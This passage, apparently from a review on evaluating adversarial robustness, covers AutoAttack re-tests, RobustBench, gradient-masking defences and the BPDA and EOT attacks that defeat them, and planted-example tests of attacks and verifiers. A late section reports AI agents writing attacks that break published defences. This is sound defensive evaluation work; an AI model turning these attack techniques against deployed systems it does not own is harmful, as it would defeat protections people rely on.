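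The next table groups the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ by training method, based on how their developers describe them. The paper doesn't group them this way. The first group includes faster versions of adversarial training and versions with extra data or extra loss terms. The second group changes how the training perturbations or their labels are chosen. The third group uses new losses, or penalties on the network's gradients, curvature or internal features.

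| Training | Networks | Fall in score (points) | Median fall | After AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, standard or close to it | 14 | 0.27 to 11.52 | 3.1 | 34.95% to 59.53% |
| Adversarial, with altered perturbations or labels | 5 | 23.01 to 39.97 | 29.3 | 26.93% to 36.64% |
| Other methods | 6 | −0.03 to 32.04 | 9.1 | 0.00% to 52.84% |

Thirteen of the 14 networks in the first group lost less than 6 percentage points. The other combined adversarial training with a new loss function, and its score fell from 55.0% to 43.48%.

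The second group shows that adversarial training alone does not make a network's published score trustworthy. Two of its networks had the highest published scores of all 25, at 68.7% and 66.9%. AutoAttack lowered these to 36.45% and 26.93%, well below the 44.04% of the older network from Mądry and colleagues. A better step size alone would not have exposed the problem, because APGD with cross-entropy left accuracies of 71.40% and 69.62%, both higher than the published scores. The targeted version of APGD lowered them to 37.54% and 29.73%. On 12 of the 14 networks in the first group, by contrast, the two versions differed by less than 4 points.

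A fall in score under AutoAttack shows how weak the original evaluation was, but gives little information about how much AutoAttack itself still overstates robustness. Small falls may also be partly due to sampling, since some of the papers had tested only a subset of the images.

One MNIST network with certified training also has a lower bound on its robust accuracy. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, its published score was 96.38%, AutoAttack gave 93.96%, and a verifier had proved at least 93.32%. AutoAttack therefore overstated the network's robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points, while the published score was at least 2.42 points too high.

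Square Attack reduced this network's robust accuracy further than the best gradient-based attack, which had left it at 94.88%. It also beat every gradient-based attack on eight of the nine MNIST networks. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, it was the weakest of the four attacks, leaving robust accuracy at 53.10%, compared with 44.28% for the targeted runs of APGD. Those targeted runs were the most dependable part of the suite, never falling more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks on any of the 49 networks. Each of the other attacks was at least 59 points behind on at least one network.

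### The score history of one CIFAR-10 network

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues released as a public challenge has been a common target for new attacks. It has a clean accuracy of 87.14%. The first scores in the table come from the leaderboard in *CIFAR10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), and all are for $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

| Year | Attack | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
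| 2017 | PGD, 20 steps | 47.04% |
| 2018 | PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 45.21% |
| 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |
| 2019 | Tuned PGD, 1,000 steps, 180 restarts | 44.51% |
| 2019 | MultiTargeted, 1,000 steps, 180 restarts | 44.03% |
| 2020 | AutoAttack | 44.04% |
| 2020 | ODI-PGD, 150 steps, 20 restarts | 44.00% |

The Distributionally Adversarial Attack optimises a distribution of perturbed images rather than each image separately. AutoAttack reached almost the same score as MultiTargeted, an attack from Gowal and colleagues, but the two used very different amounts of computation.

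In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) got the lowest score in the table by changing only the starting points. Ordinary restarts begin at random points in the ball, but the network's logits at those points are nearly the same. Their method, ODI (output-diversified initialisation), draws a random number between −1 and 1 for each class and takes two gradient steps to raise the sum of the logits weighted by those numbers. PGD then starts from the resulting point. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the logits at these starting points were about 15 times farther apart than those at uniformly random ones.

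This helps explain why extra restarts of ordinary PGD often find so little. With 20 restarts and equal computation, ODI lowered the network's score from 46.06% to 44.45%. The tuned version in the table used up to 3,000 steps per image, while MultiTargeted used 180,000. On the MNIST network from the same challenge series, it lowered the score to 88.13%, slightly below the 88.21% from ordinary PGD.

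The CIFAR-10 network lost 3.04 points, or 304 of the 10,000 test images, between the first PGD score and the last entry in the table. It had lost 2.33 of those points by August 2018, and the last three scores differ by at most four images. The total loss is typical of the standard adversarially trained networks in the re-test, whose median loss was 3.1 points.

We would expect this levelling-off if robust accuracy were just under 44%, but it isn't proof. Nearly all the progress came from attacks that follow gradients, and these could all miss the same adversarial examples. Croce and colleagues also raise the concern that researchers have tested new attacks on this network so often that some may be fitted to it and work less well on others. By 2021 the best attack on the network's leaderboard was only 0.03 percentage points ahead of the second, a difference of three images.

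### RobustBench

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on networks that other researchers submit, so that every entry on its leaderboard has been through the same test. A submission needs a public paper and the trained weights, though the maintainers may keep the weights private. They also temporarily list unverified scores when a network's developers have run AutoAttack themselves.

In the 2021 version of the paper, the leaderboards covered more than 120 evaluations. These were the CIFAR-10 leaders at $\varepsilon = 8/255$:

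| Network | Date | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, extra data | March 2021 | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| WideResNet-70-16, extra data | October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.88% | 65.87% |
| WideResNet-106-16, synthetic data | March 2021 | 88.50% | 64.64% | 64.58% |

The two numbers in each name give the network's depth in layers and its width relative to an ordinary ResNet. These networks are far larger than any that an exact verifier has handled. Croce and colleagues note that the leading entries were still variants of PGD adversarial training, improved by methods such as adding extra data and averaging the weights over training. The best network in the 2020 re-test had scored 59.53%, so the leading score rose by 7 points in about a year. The test stayed the same, so the increase came from better defences.

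The "best known" score for each network is the lowest that any attack has produced. For these networks, it comes from adding MultiTargeted to AutoAttack, which caused each network to misclassify between one and six more images. AutoAttack had therefore already found nearly all the failures that MultiTargeted could find. But MultiTargeted also follows gradients and resembles the targeted part of AutoAttack, so a different kind of attack might still find more.

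On ImageNet, the re-test included a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 63.4% on clean images and 27.6% under AutoAttack at $\varepsilon = 4/255$, measured on 1,000 images. Five years later, the ConvNeXt-L that Doldo and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 58.15% under PGD. The attacks differ, so the two figures give only a rough idea of progress.

PGD and AutoAttack remain the usual tests. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PGD as the foundation of most evaluations and AutoAttack as the default benchmark for defences. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark, but notes that it includes no ordinary networks for comparison. It adds them and reports that the newest robust networks come closer to the clean accuracy of ordinary networks than early ones did, though the gap is still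 substantial, especially on CIFAR-100. This gap is easy to overlook on a leaderboard that ranks networks by accuracy under attack.

### AttackBench and the best known distance

RobustBench uses one set of attacks to compare defences. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the attacks themselves, testing 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on the same five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. It allowed each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and kept the closest adversarial example the attack found, even if later steps moved away from it.

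Their optimality score compares each attack with the best result of all the attacks combined. For each image, they take the smallest distance at which any attack succeeded. These distances give the lowest known curve of accuracy against $\varepsilon$. Let $A^*$ be the area under that curve up to $\varepsilon_0$, the point where it reaches zero, let $A$ be the area under the curve of the attack being scored, and let $\rho$ be clean accuracy. The score on one network is

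$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

An attack that matches the best known distance on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0%. The overall score is the average over the networks.

Suppose two correctly classified images have best known distances of 0.02 and 0.06. Then $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.06, and $A^*$ is the mean distance, 0.04. An attack that finds an adversarial example at 0.03 for the first image and none within 0.06 for the second has $A = 0.045$, so its score is $0.015/0.02$, or 75%.

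The score depends on what the other attacks found. If the first image had an adversarial example at 0.01 that every attack missed, an attack with distances of 0.02 and 0.06 would still score 100%, but it would score only 80% against the true distances. Adding more attacks improves the reference, but they can all fail on the same image, particularly when they all follow gradients.

For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, targeted APGD ranked first on both datasets, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. No attack reached 100% for any type of perturbation. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

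The same attack could score very differently in different software libraries. For perturbations measured by $\ell_1$ distance on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code but only about 26% in the ART library. ART used five random restarts by default instead of one, so it exhausted the allowed passes before it could search smaller balls. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations on ImageNet, APGD scored 39.1% in its original code and 97% in another library, AdvLib. The main difference Cinà and colleagues identified was the default loss, which was cross-entropy in the original code and the rescaled margin loss in AdvLib.

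They also found programming errors, including one that crashed an attack when a label was out of range. A poor default setting is harder to notice than a crash because it only raises the robustness score. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, therefore advise auditing an attack's code before relying on its results. Readers can't tell which test a paper ran from the attack's name alone. They also need the implementation, the loss and the number of steps and restarts.

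### Limits of a fixed suite

AutoAttack's good record applies mainly to the kinds of network that RobustBench accepts. The leaderboard excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks with random components, and networks that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Standard attacks often fail on such networks even when their defences add little real robustness. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may bias the leaderboard and plan to relax them if reliable standard tests appear.

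One fixed attack procedure isn't enough for networks with random components. Such a network can label the same image differently from run to run, so its robust accuracy needs a different definition. In the 2020 re-test, Croce and Hein had to modify their attacks for these networks. They averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step, averaged Square Attack's loss over 20 passes, and left FAB out. Scores fell in all nine tests of randomised defences, by more than 10 points in seven of them. The published scores were therefore too high, but Croce and colleagues warn that averaging gradients may still not be sufficient.

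A network can also meet the entry rules and still be a poor fit for the suite. One such network keeps only the largest outputs in each hidden layer, which makes its output jump as the image changes. AutoAttack lowered its published score from 52.4% to 18.50%, and running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered it to 7.40%.

Square Attack had already beaten the gradient-based attacks on this network by more than 10 points. That is suspicious because an attack with access to gradients has more information and should normally do better. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the other attacks have finished. Only this network triggered it in the 2021 leaderboard. The warning can't detect adversarial examples that all four attacks miss.

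Developers can also tune their training to the suite, even without intending to. Suppose a group trains 20 versions of a network, all with a true robust accuracy of 50%, and AutoAttack overstates this by between 1 and 3 points depending on the version. If the group publishes the version with the highest score, it reports 53%, although that version is no more robust than the others. Running AutoAttack on it again would also give 53%.

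Partly to guard against this kind of adaptation, RobustBench invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, each designed for one particular defence. Its maintainers see these as a complement to AutoAttack, but note that they take a lot of time and "cannot be standardized by definition". Most entries will therefore probably not be tested with one.

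## Defences that mislead gradient-based attacks

On the kinds of network that RobustBench excludes, the gradient can be useless to an attack even when the perturbation ball contains many adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking. It raises accuracy under attack without changing robust accuracy, so the whole increase is overstatement. Masked gradients have caused overstatements of more than 50 percentage points, far more than ordinary search failures caused on small ReLU networks.

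Researchers expose gradient masking with adaptive attacks, which they design after a defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three forms of masking caused by a defence's design and gives a way to overcome each.

### Three forms of masking and their remedies

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, either because part of the defence has no useful derivative or because of numerical errors. For example, suppose a defence rounds the input $x$ to the nearest 0.1 before passing it to the one-input network used earlier. Without rounding, the network's margin is $0.45 - \max(0, x) + \max(0, 2x - 1)$, which is negative only for $x$ between 0.45 and 0.55. Rounding makes the margin constant between jumps, so its gradient there is zero and PGD stays wherever it starts. But inputs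 between 0.45 and 0.55 are still adversarial, because they all round to 0.5, where the margin is −0.05.

The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence in the forward pass but replaces the troublesome part with a smooth stand-in when it computes the gradient. If that part is a preprocessor $g$ that changes the image only slightly, the stand-in can be a function that does nothing:

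$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla f(u)\,\big|_{u = g(x)}$$

In the rounding example, a run that starts at 0.2 with a step size of 0.1 now finds a slope of −1 at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and reaches the adversarial example at 0.5. Athalye and colleagues found that the forward pass has to use the real defence. When they used the stand-in in both passes, the attack worked far less well on one defence and not at all on another. BPDA can also fail. On the binarized networks described earlier, PGD used a similar stand-in and still overstated robust accuracy by up to 47 points.

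Stochastic gradients come from random components. One ImageNet defence resizes a picture of 299×299 pixels to a random size of up to 330×330 and pads it at random to 331×331, which allows 12,528 combinations. A perturbation fitted to one combination may not work on the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over $n$ random draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$ before each step:

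$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x)\big)$$

Averaging the gradient over many random draws makes the signs that PGD uses more likely to be correct. Suppose the gradient for one colour value is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. A single draw has the correct sign 58% of the time, while the average of 100 draws has the correct sign 98% of the time.

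Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence evaluates a network many times in a loop. If each of 100 rounds halves the gradient, about $10^{-30}$ of it remains. Defense-GAN, for example, uses such a loop to replace each image with the closest one that an image generator $G$ can produce. An attacker can get around this by reparameterisation, which restricts the search to images that the loop should leave unchanged. The attacker writes the image as $G(z)$ and varies $z$, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

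Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples for Defense-GAN on MNIST that would defeat a perfect version of the defence. The actual defence only approximates the closest image its generator can produce, so it altered these examples. A second attack, based on BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time. The remaining 55% accuracy therefore depends on imperfections in the defence rather than on its basic idea.

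### Nine defences from one conference

The study covered nine defences, including Defense-GAN, from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). These were all the accepted defences that claimed robustness to an attacker with full access to the network and offered no proof. The table shows those with both a claimed and a final accuracy. The distance limit was $\varepsilon = 0.031$ (about 8/255), except for the image transformations, which used an $\ell_2$ limit, and cascade adversarial training, which used 0.015.

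| Defence | Dataset | Claimed | After adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, strongest version | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

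Thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one before classifying it.

Accuracy fell to 0% for a method that switches off random units. Its developers had tested it with only one gradient step, while Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step. Accuracy fell to 5% for a method of detecting adversarial examples, which its developers had not proposed as a defence. The ninth entry, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy, in line with their claims. Seven of the nine therefore relied on masked gradients, and the other two were forms of adversarial training.

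Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy under attack from 47% to 30%. The network had been trained only on adversarial examples from a weak attack designed for the encoding, so it had not learned to resist stronger attacks.

### Optimising the wrong objective

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes a more general problem. The goal is low error at the worst point in the ball around each input, but the error under a particular attack is only a surrogate for this. A training method can improve the surrogate either by making the model more robust or by making the attack miss more of the model's errors. Uesato and colleagues used gradient-free attacks to reduce the accuracy of several published defences to near zero.

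Logit pairing can mislead gradient-based attacks even though it has no random or non-differentiable parts. It adds a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the logits for an image and those for an adversarial version of it. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reported that this raised accuracy on ImageNet under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. Four months later, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reported an accuracy of 0.6% for a network trained this way. The penalty applies only at the point that PGD reaches during training, so a network can reduce it by making the loss harder to increase in a short PGD run.

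A version that needs less computation pairs unaltered images with each other. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* calls its apparent success surprising, since the paired images often belong to different classes. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* found that this version only made the attacker's search harder. Pairing with adversarial images seemed to add some robustness, but much less than its developers had claimed.

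### Thirteen defences and their developers' own adaptive attacks

By 2020 developers included adaptive tests with nearly all new defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them. They state that almost all thirteen had undergone adaptive tests, but also report that three of the defence papers contained no explicit analysis of this kind.

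One of the thirteen uses error-correcting codes. The re-test went as follows.

1. The defence assigns each class a code word of zeros and ones and trains a separate network to predict each digit. It then chooses the class whose code word is closest to the networks' outputs. The developers reported an accuracy of 57% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.031$.
2. Tramèr and colleagues noticed a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. This can't be the true robust accuracy, because all balls of that size share the same grey image, so the developers' attack must have been failing.
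3. The code suggested why. It passed each network's output through a function that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and then took a logarithm. The attack's loss took another logarithm. This chain of operations is numerically unstable and can ruin the gradient.
4. They removed the squeezing function and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss. Accuracy fell below 20%.
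5. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts, and counted a success at any step of a run. Accuracy fell below 5%.

The table shows six of the defences, all on CIFAR-10. The asymmetrical method has two versions, both of which may also reject an image as suspicious.

| Defence | ε | Earlier accuracy | After re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest outputs only, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
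| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble of deliberately diverse networks | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Blending the image with others (Mixup inference) | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Deleting and reconstructing pixels (ME-Net), with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, first version | 8/255 | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, second version | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

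The defence in the first row is the type that triggered AutoAttack's warning. The network's output jumps even when the image changes by less than 0.1%, so the gradient at a single point describes only a tiny flat region around it. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image at each of 100 steps, or two million gradients per image. That is too much computation for most general-purpose attacks to run on every network.

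The ensemble of diverse networks appeared robust because its developers tested it with too little computation, using ten PGD steps of size $\varepsilon/10$, and not because of any obvious gradient masking. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%. Three repetitions of the attack lowered it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image far away and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image, lowered it to 0%.

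Tramèr and colleagues at first expected asymmetrical adversarial training to hold up. The defence trains one detector per class, and one version predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. The developers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes, but that loss can grow without changing the prediction, for instance if every detector's score rises by the same amount. The new attack raised one wrong class's score relative to the highest score among the other classes, and accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. Tuning the step size or adding restarts would not have fixed the developers' attack, because even the input that maximises its loss within the ball need not be an adversarial example.

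Mixup inference added almost nothing in the end. The underlying network had an accuracy of 42.5% without it, compared with 43.9% with it.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

A 2024 defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" shows that these problems persist. It stacks noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the class scores from several layers of the network. The combining rule, CrossMax, rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then outputs the third-highest score for each class across the layers.

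In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its developers' code and attacked it on 100 test images at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. In the fourth to sixth rows, each attack adds something to the one before.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
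| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Gradients from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and an adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a copy of the network that replaces CrossMax with a plain average. The adversarial examples for the copy also fooled the real defence, so CrossMax had been preventing the attack from finding them. The final figures come from only 100 images, so they have a sampling error of about 6 points either way, which is small compared with the 51-point drop from AutoAttack's score.

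Attacks can contain errors too. In the first version of this re-test, each stage of the attack measured distance from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the perturbations were ten times larger than allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug. As a simple safeguard against understating robustness, Zhang and colleagues now save the adversarial examples to disk and check them with a separate program.

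### Diffusion-based purification

Diffusion-based purification adds noise to an image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of network used to generate images, before classifying the result. The best-known version, DiffPure, is randomized and runs dozens of denoising steps. An attack has to handle both, and computing the full gradient through all the steps takes a lot of memory. *ADBM* (2024) describes earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure as insufficient. Its attack computes the full gradient by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them all, and uses many PGD steps and EOT draws.

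The simplest form of BPDA, which treats the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients, approximates the full gradient poorly for diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how different purifiers change unaltered images. Blurring and JPEG compression change them little, so the approximation works fairly well. Diffusion models make larger, structured changes, so the approximate gradient no longer matches the real one. A failed BPDA attack of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a diffusion purifier is robust.

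*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests diffusion-based purifiers against an attacker who also knows the random draws. It concludes that the purifiers rely mainly on randomness to avoid effective attacks and cannot remove adversarial perturbations. How much this matters depends on what the attacker can know. Athalye and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the distribution of the draws but not the draws themselves.

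*TARO* (2026) reports that a more recent attack, DiffBreak, reduced the accuracy of two diffusion purifiers to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. DiffBreak makes smooth, low-frequency changes chosen to look natural, and these don't have to stay within a fixed $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ distance. The result therefore shows that these purifiers fail against another realistic kind of change, but it doesn't give an upper bound on their robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. *TARO* also proposes its own purifier, which does better under this attack but still needs to be tested by other groups.

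### Attacks written by AI agents

Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, so most defences never face one from outside researchers. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do this work. It contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and has to write an attack. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the attacked images is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones.

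The agents worked in four stages. The table shows the number of published implementations, out of 51, for which the best agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed each stage.

| Stage | Implementations completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and return class scores | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful single-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a successful PGD attack | 11 |

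Half of the 40 failures came before the agent had a working forward pass, so they reflect difficulties with the software and are not evidence about the defences' robustness. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow library. When an agent did get a gradient that led in the wrong direction, the problem that BPDA and EOT address, it never correctly identified a fix. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

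Success rates rose quickly. In the July 2025 conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that an agent based on Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and the best combination of agents broke 37%. On the simplified defences, the best combination broke 87%. Newer models are much more capable at programming, so these figures are best treated as a minimum for what agents can do now. A success on the benchmark does not prove that the original defence is broken, because Carlini and colleagues may have used simplified versions or poor settings for some defences.

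Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because no single strategy works on every defence. But an AI agent can read each defence's code and write a new attack for it, so it doesn't rely on a single strategy. *Claudini* (2026), which uses AI agents to develop attacks on language models, argues that such attacks should become the minimum test for any defence.

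### Warning signs

Some signs of masking are visible without a new attack. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack, which doesn't use the network's gradients, does better than a white-box attack, which does.
- Accuracy stays above zero when $\varepsilon$ is unlimited.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks do not.
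- A larger $\varepsilon$ doesn't lower accuracy.

None of these should be possible if the attack is working well. With unlimited $\varepsilon$, for instance, the attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so if the attack still fails, the fault is in its search. Carlini, Athalye and others later wrote a guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which Tramèr and colleagues cite for standard checks such as adding steps and restarts.

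A warning sign means that the attack is weak, but the network may still be robust. In the 2020 re-test, the MNIST network with certified training showed the second sign, although a verifier had proved the network robust on most images.

The absence of warning signs proves even less. Most of these checks compare one attack with another, so they can't detect a problem when all the attacks miss the same adversarial examples. The check with unlimited $\varepsilon$ tests a much easier search than the one inside the ball. Ensemble everything everywhere passed a version of it, because unlimited attacks produced recognisable pictures of the target class, which suggested that its gradients were useful. Inside the ball, however, its loss had many spikes that stopped ordinary PGD. Tramèr and colleagues also found no clear warning signs in the published tests of a detector that was reported to catch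 71.4% of adversarial examples, yet their attack lowered its detection rate to 0%.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, observed that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. They argue that the signs don't cover every case of masking, especially in networks with random noise. Athalye and colleagues gave a similar warning with their original list.

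### Why the average drop is not a correction factor

Correcting other published scores by the average drop in these re-tests would give some impossible results. The seven drops in the table from Tramèr and colleagues average about 31 points. Subtracting that from the score of the AD-CERT network for CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ would lower it from 36.69% to below 6%, although the network's verified accuracy is 35.84%.

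The correction fails because the re-tested defences are not a random sample of networks. Researchers tend to choose defences that look suspicious or claim something new. Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate different ideas, and kept only one where they expected two to fail in the same way. They did not select on the results of their attacks, but choosing for variety still gives little weight to the many similar networks with adversarial training. Carlini and colleagues deliberately included only a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, and left out most of the other defences they considered because the code would not run. They also point out that researchers rarely treat breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so published attacks tend to cover failures that several defences share.

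The ICLR study is less selective because it included every eligible defence from one conference. Averaging its results would still mislead, because accuracy collapsed for most of the defences that masked gradients but hardly changed for the two based on adversarial training. It is more informative to compare a network's score with the scores of networks that work in the same way. For adversarial training without unusual components, later attacks have usually lowered accuracy by a few points, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as empirically robust. A defence that adds rounding, randomness or a loop needs to be tested with an attack designed for that component.

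## Tests with adversarial examples planted in advance

A failed attack on a network can mean either that the network is robust or that the search was too weak. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by building a network with a planted adversarial example for a chosen image, so that they know one exists without running a verifier. An attack that misses the planted example is too weak, and a verifier that reports the network as robust on that image has produced a false proof.

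### Testing a defence's own attack

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to check the attacks developers had used to test their own defences. They compare the method to a unit test in programming, which runs one piece of code on a case with a known answer. For each image, the test works as follows.

1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last. These layers turn an image into a list of features.
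2. Draw random points from the perturbation ball, usually 999 from the interior and one from a corner, where every colour value has changed by the full $\varepsilon$.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes. The original image and the interior points belong to class 0, and the corner point belongs to class 1. If the layer can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the defence's own attack on the new network, starting from the original image, and record whether it finds a point of class 1 inside the ball.

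The new network puts the original image in class 0 and the corner point in class 1. The corner point is within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so it is an adversarial example by construction. The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds this point or any other adversarial example. Zimmermann and colleagues required a score of at least 0.95.

The test must also be hard enough. Its designers moved the new decision boundary very close to the planted point, which leaves less room for other adversarial examples, and measured how often a purely random search succeeded. If random search does almost as well as the attack, a high score is little evidence that the attack is strong. A test can also be too hard, because the planted example may be more difficult to find than any in the original network. The designers therefore recommend starting with the hardest version and making it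 easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. An attack fails the test if no version gives it both a high score and a clear lead over random search.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. For eleven of the defences, the developers' own attacks failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven, and Zimmermann's team broke the other two.

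One of these two was a variant of adversarial training with a reported accuracy under attack of 60.15%. The developers' attack found an adversarial example in only 4% of the modified networks because of an error in their code. Some layers rescale their inputs using running statistics, and the code kept updating these statistics, so the network changed during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The test score rose to 1.0, and the defence's accuracy fell to 1% or less.

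The other was a detector that rejects suspicious images. An attack on it has to change the label and also avoid rejection, so Zimmermann and colleagues ran one test in which the planted example had to pass the detector and another in which it had to trigger the detector. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one test by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The developers' attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. An adaptive attack with both goals scored 0.99 and lowered the defence's robust accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

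Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the label the network predicted instead of the true label. When the network had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake, which raised the score. The test can't catch this error because its modified networks always classify the original image correctly, so the predicted and true labels are the same. In the other, random search succeeded on more than 75% of the images, so the test was too easy to be informative.

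Even the improved attack failed the test on four defences, although it had broken them. A low score therefore means that a stronger attack may exist, even when the current one already succeeds on many inputs. A high score is weaker evidence, because the original network's adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted ones. Because all thirteen defences turned out to be far weaker than reported, the study doesn't show how PGD or AutoAttack would score on a network that is actually robust.

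### Planting examples that strong attacks miss

Zimmermann and colleagues planted adversarial examples that a competent attack should find. A test for verifiers needs examples that are hard for attacks to find, because most verifiers run a quick attack before they attempt a proof. If that attack finds the planted example, the proof procedure is never tested.

Such a test is useful because a false proof can go unnoticed. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proving every problem in the vision-transformer benchmark. No other entrant could produce an adversarial example for any of them, so nothing contradicted the claim. The organisers later traced the result to a problem with an external solver that Marabou used.

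In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks with planted adversarial examples that are hard to find. Each network learns 20 random inputs with random labels. Ten have a planted adversarial example. The other ten have none, so a verifier's developers can't assume that every correct answer is "not robust". Each planted example differs from its input by at least 98% of $\varepsilon$ in every value, so it lies close to a corner of the ball.

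The training loss has two parts:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; \lambda - [f_{t}(x'_i) - f_{y}(x'_i)]\big) \;+\; L_{\text{adv}}$$

Here $x'_i$ is the planted point for input $i$, $y$ is the true label, $t$ is the chosen wrong label and $n$ is 10. The first part is positive until the wrong label leads by $\lambda = 0.01$, and zero after that. The second part, $L_{\text{adv}}$, is ordinary adversarial training on all 20 inputs, which removes the adversarial examples that PGD can find.

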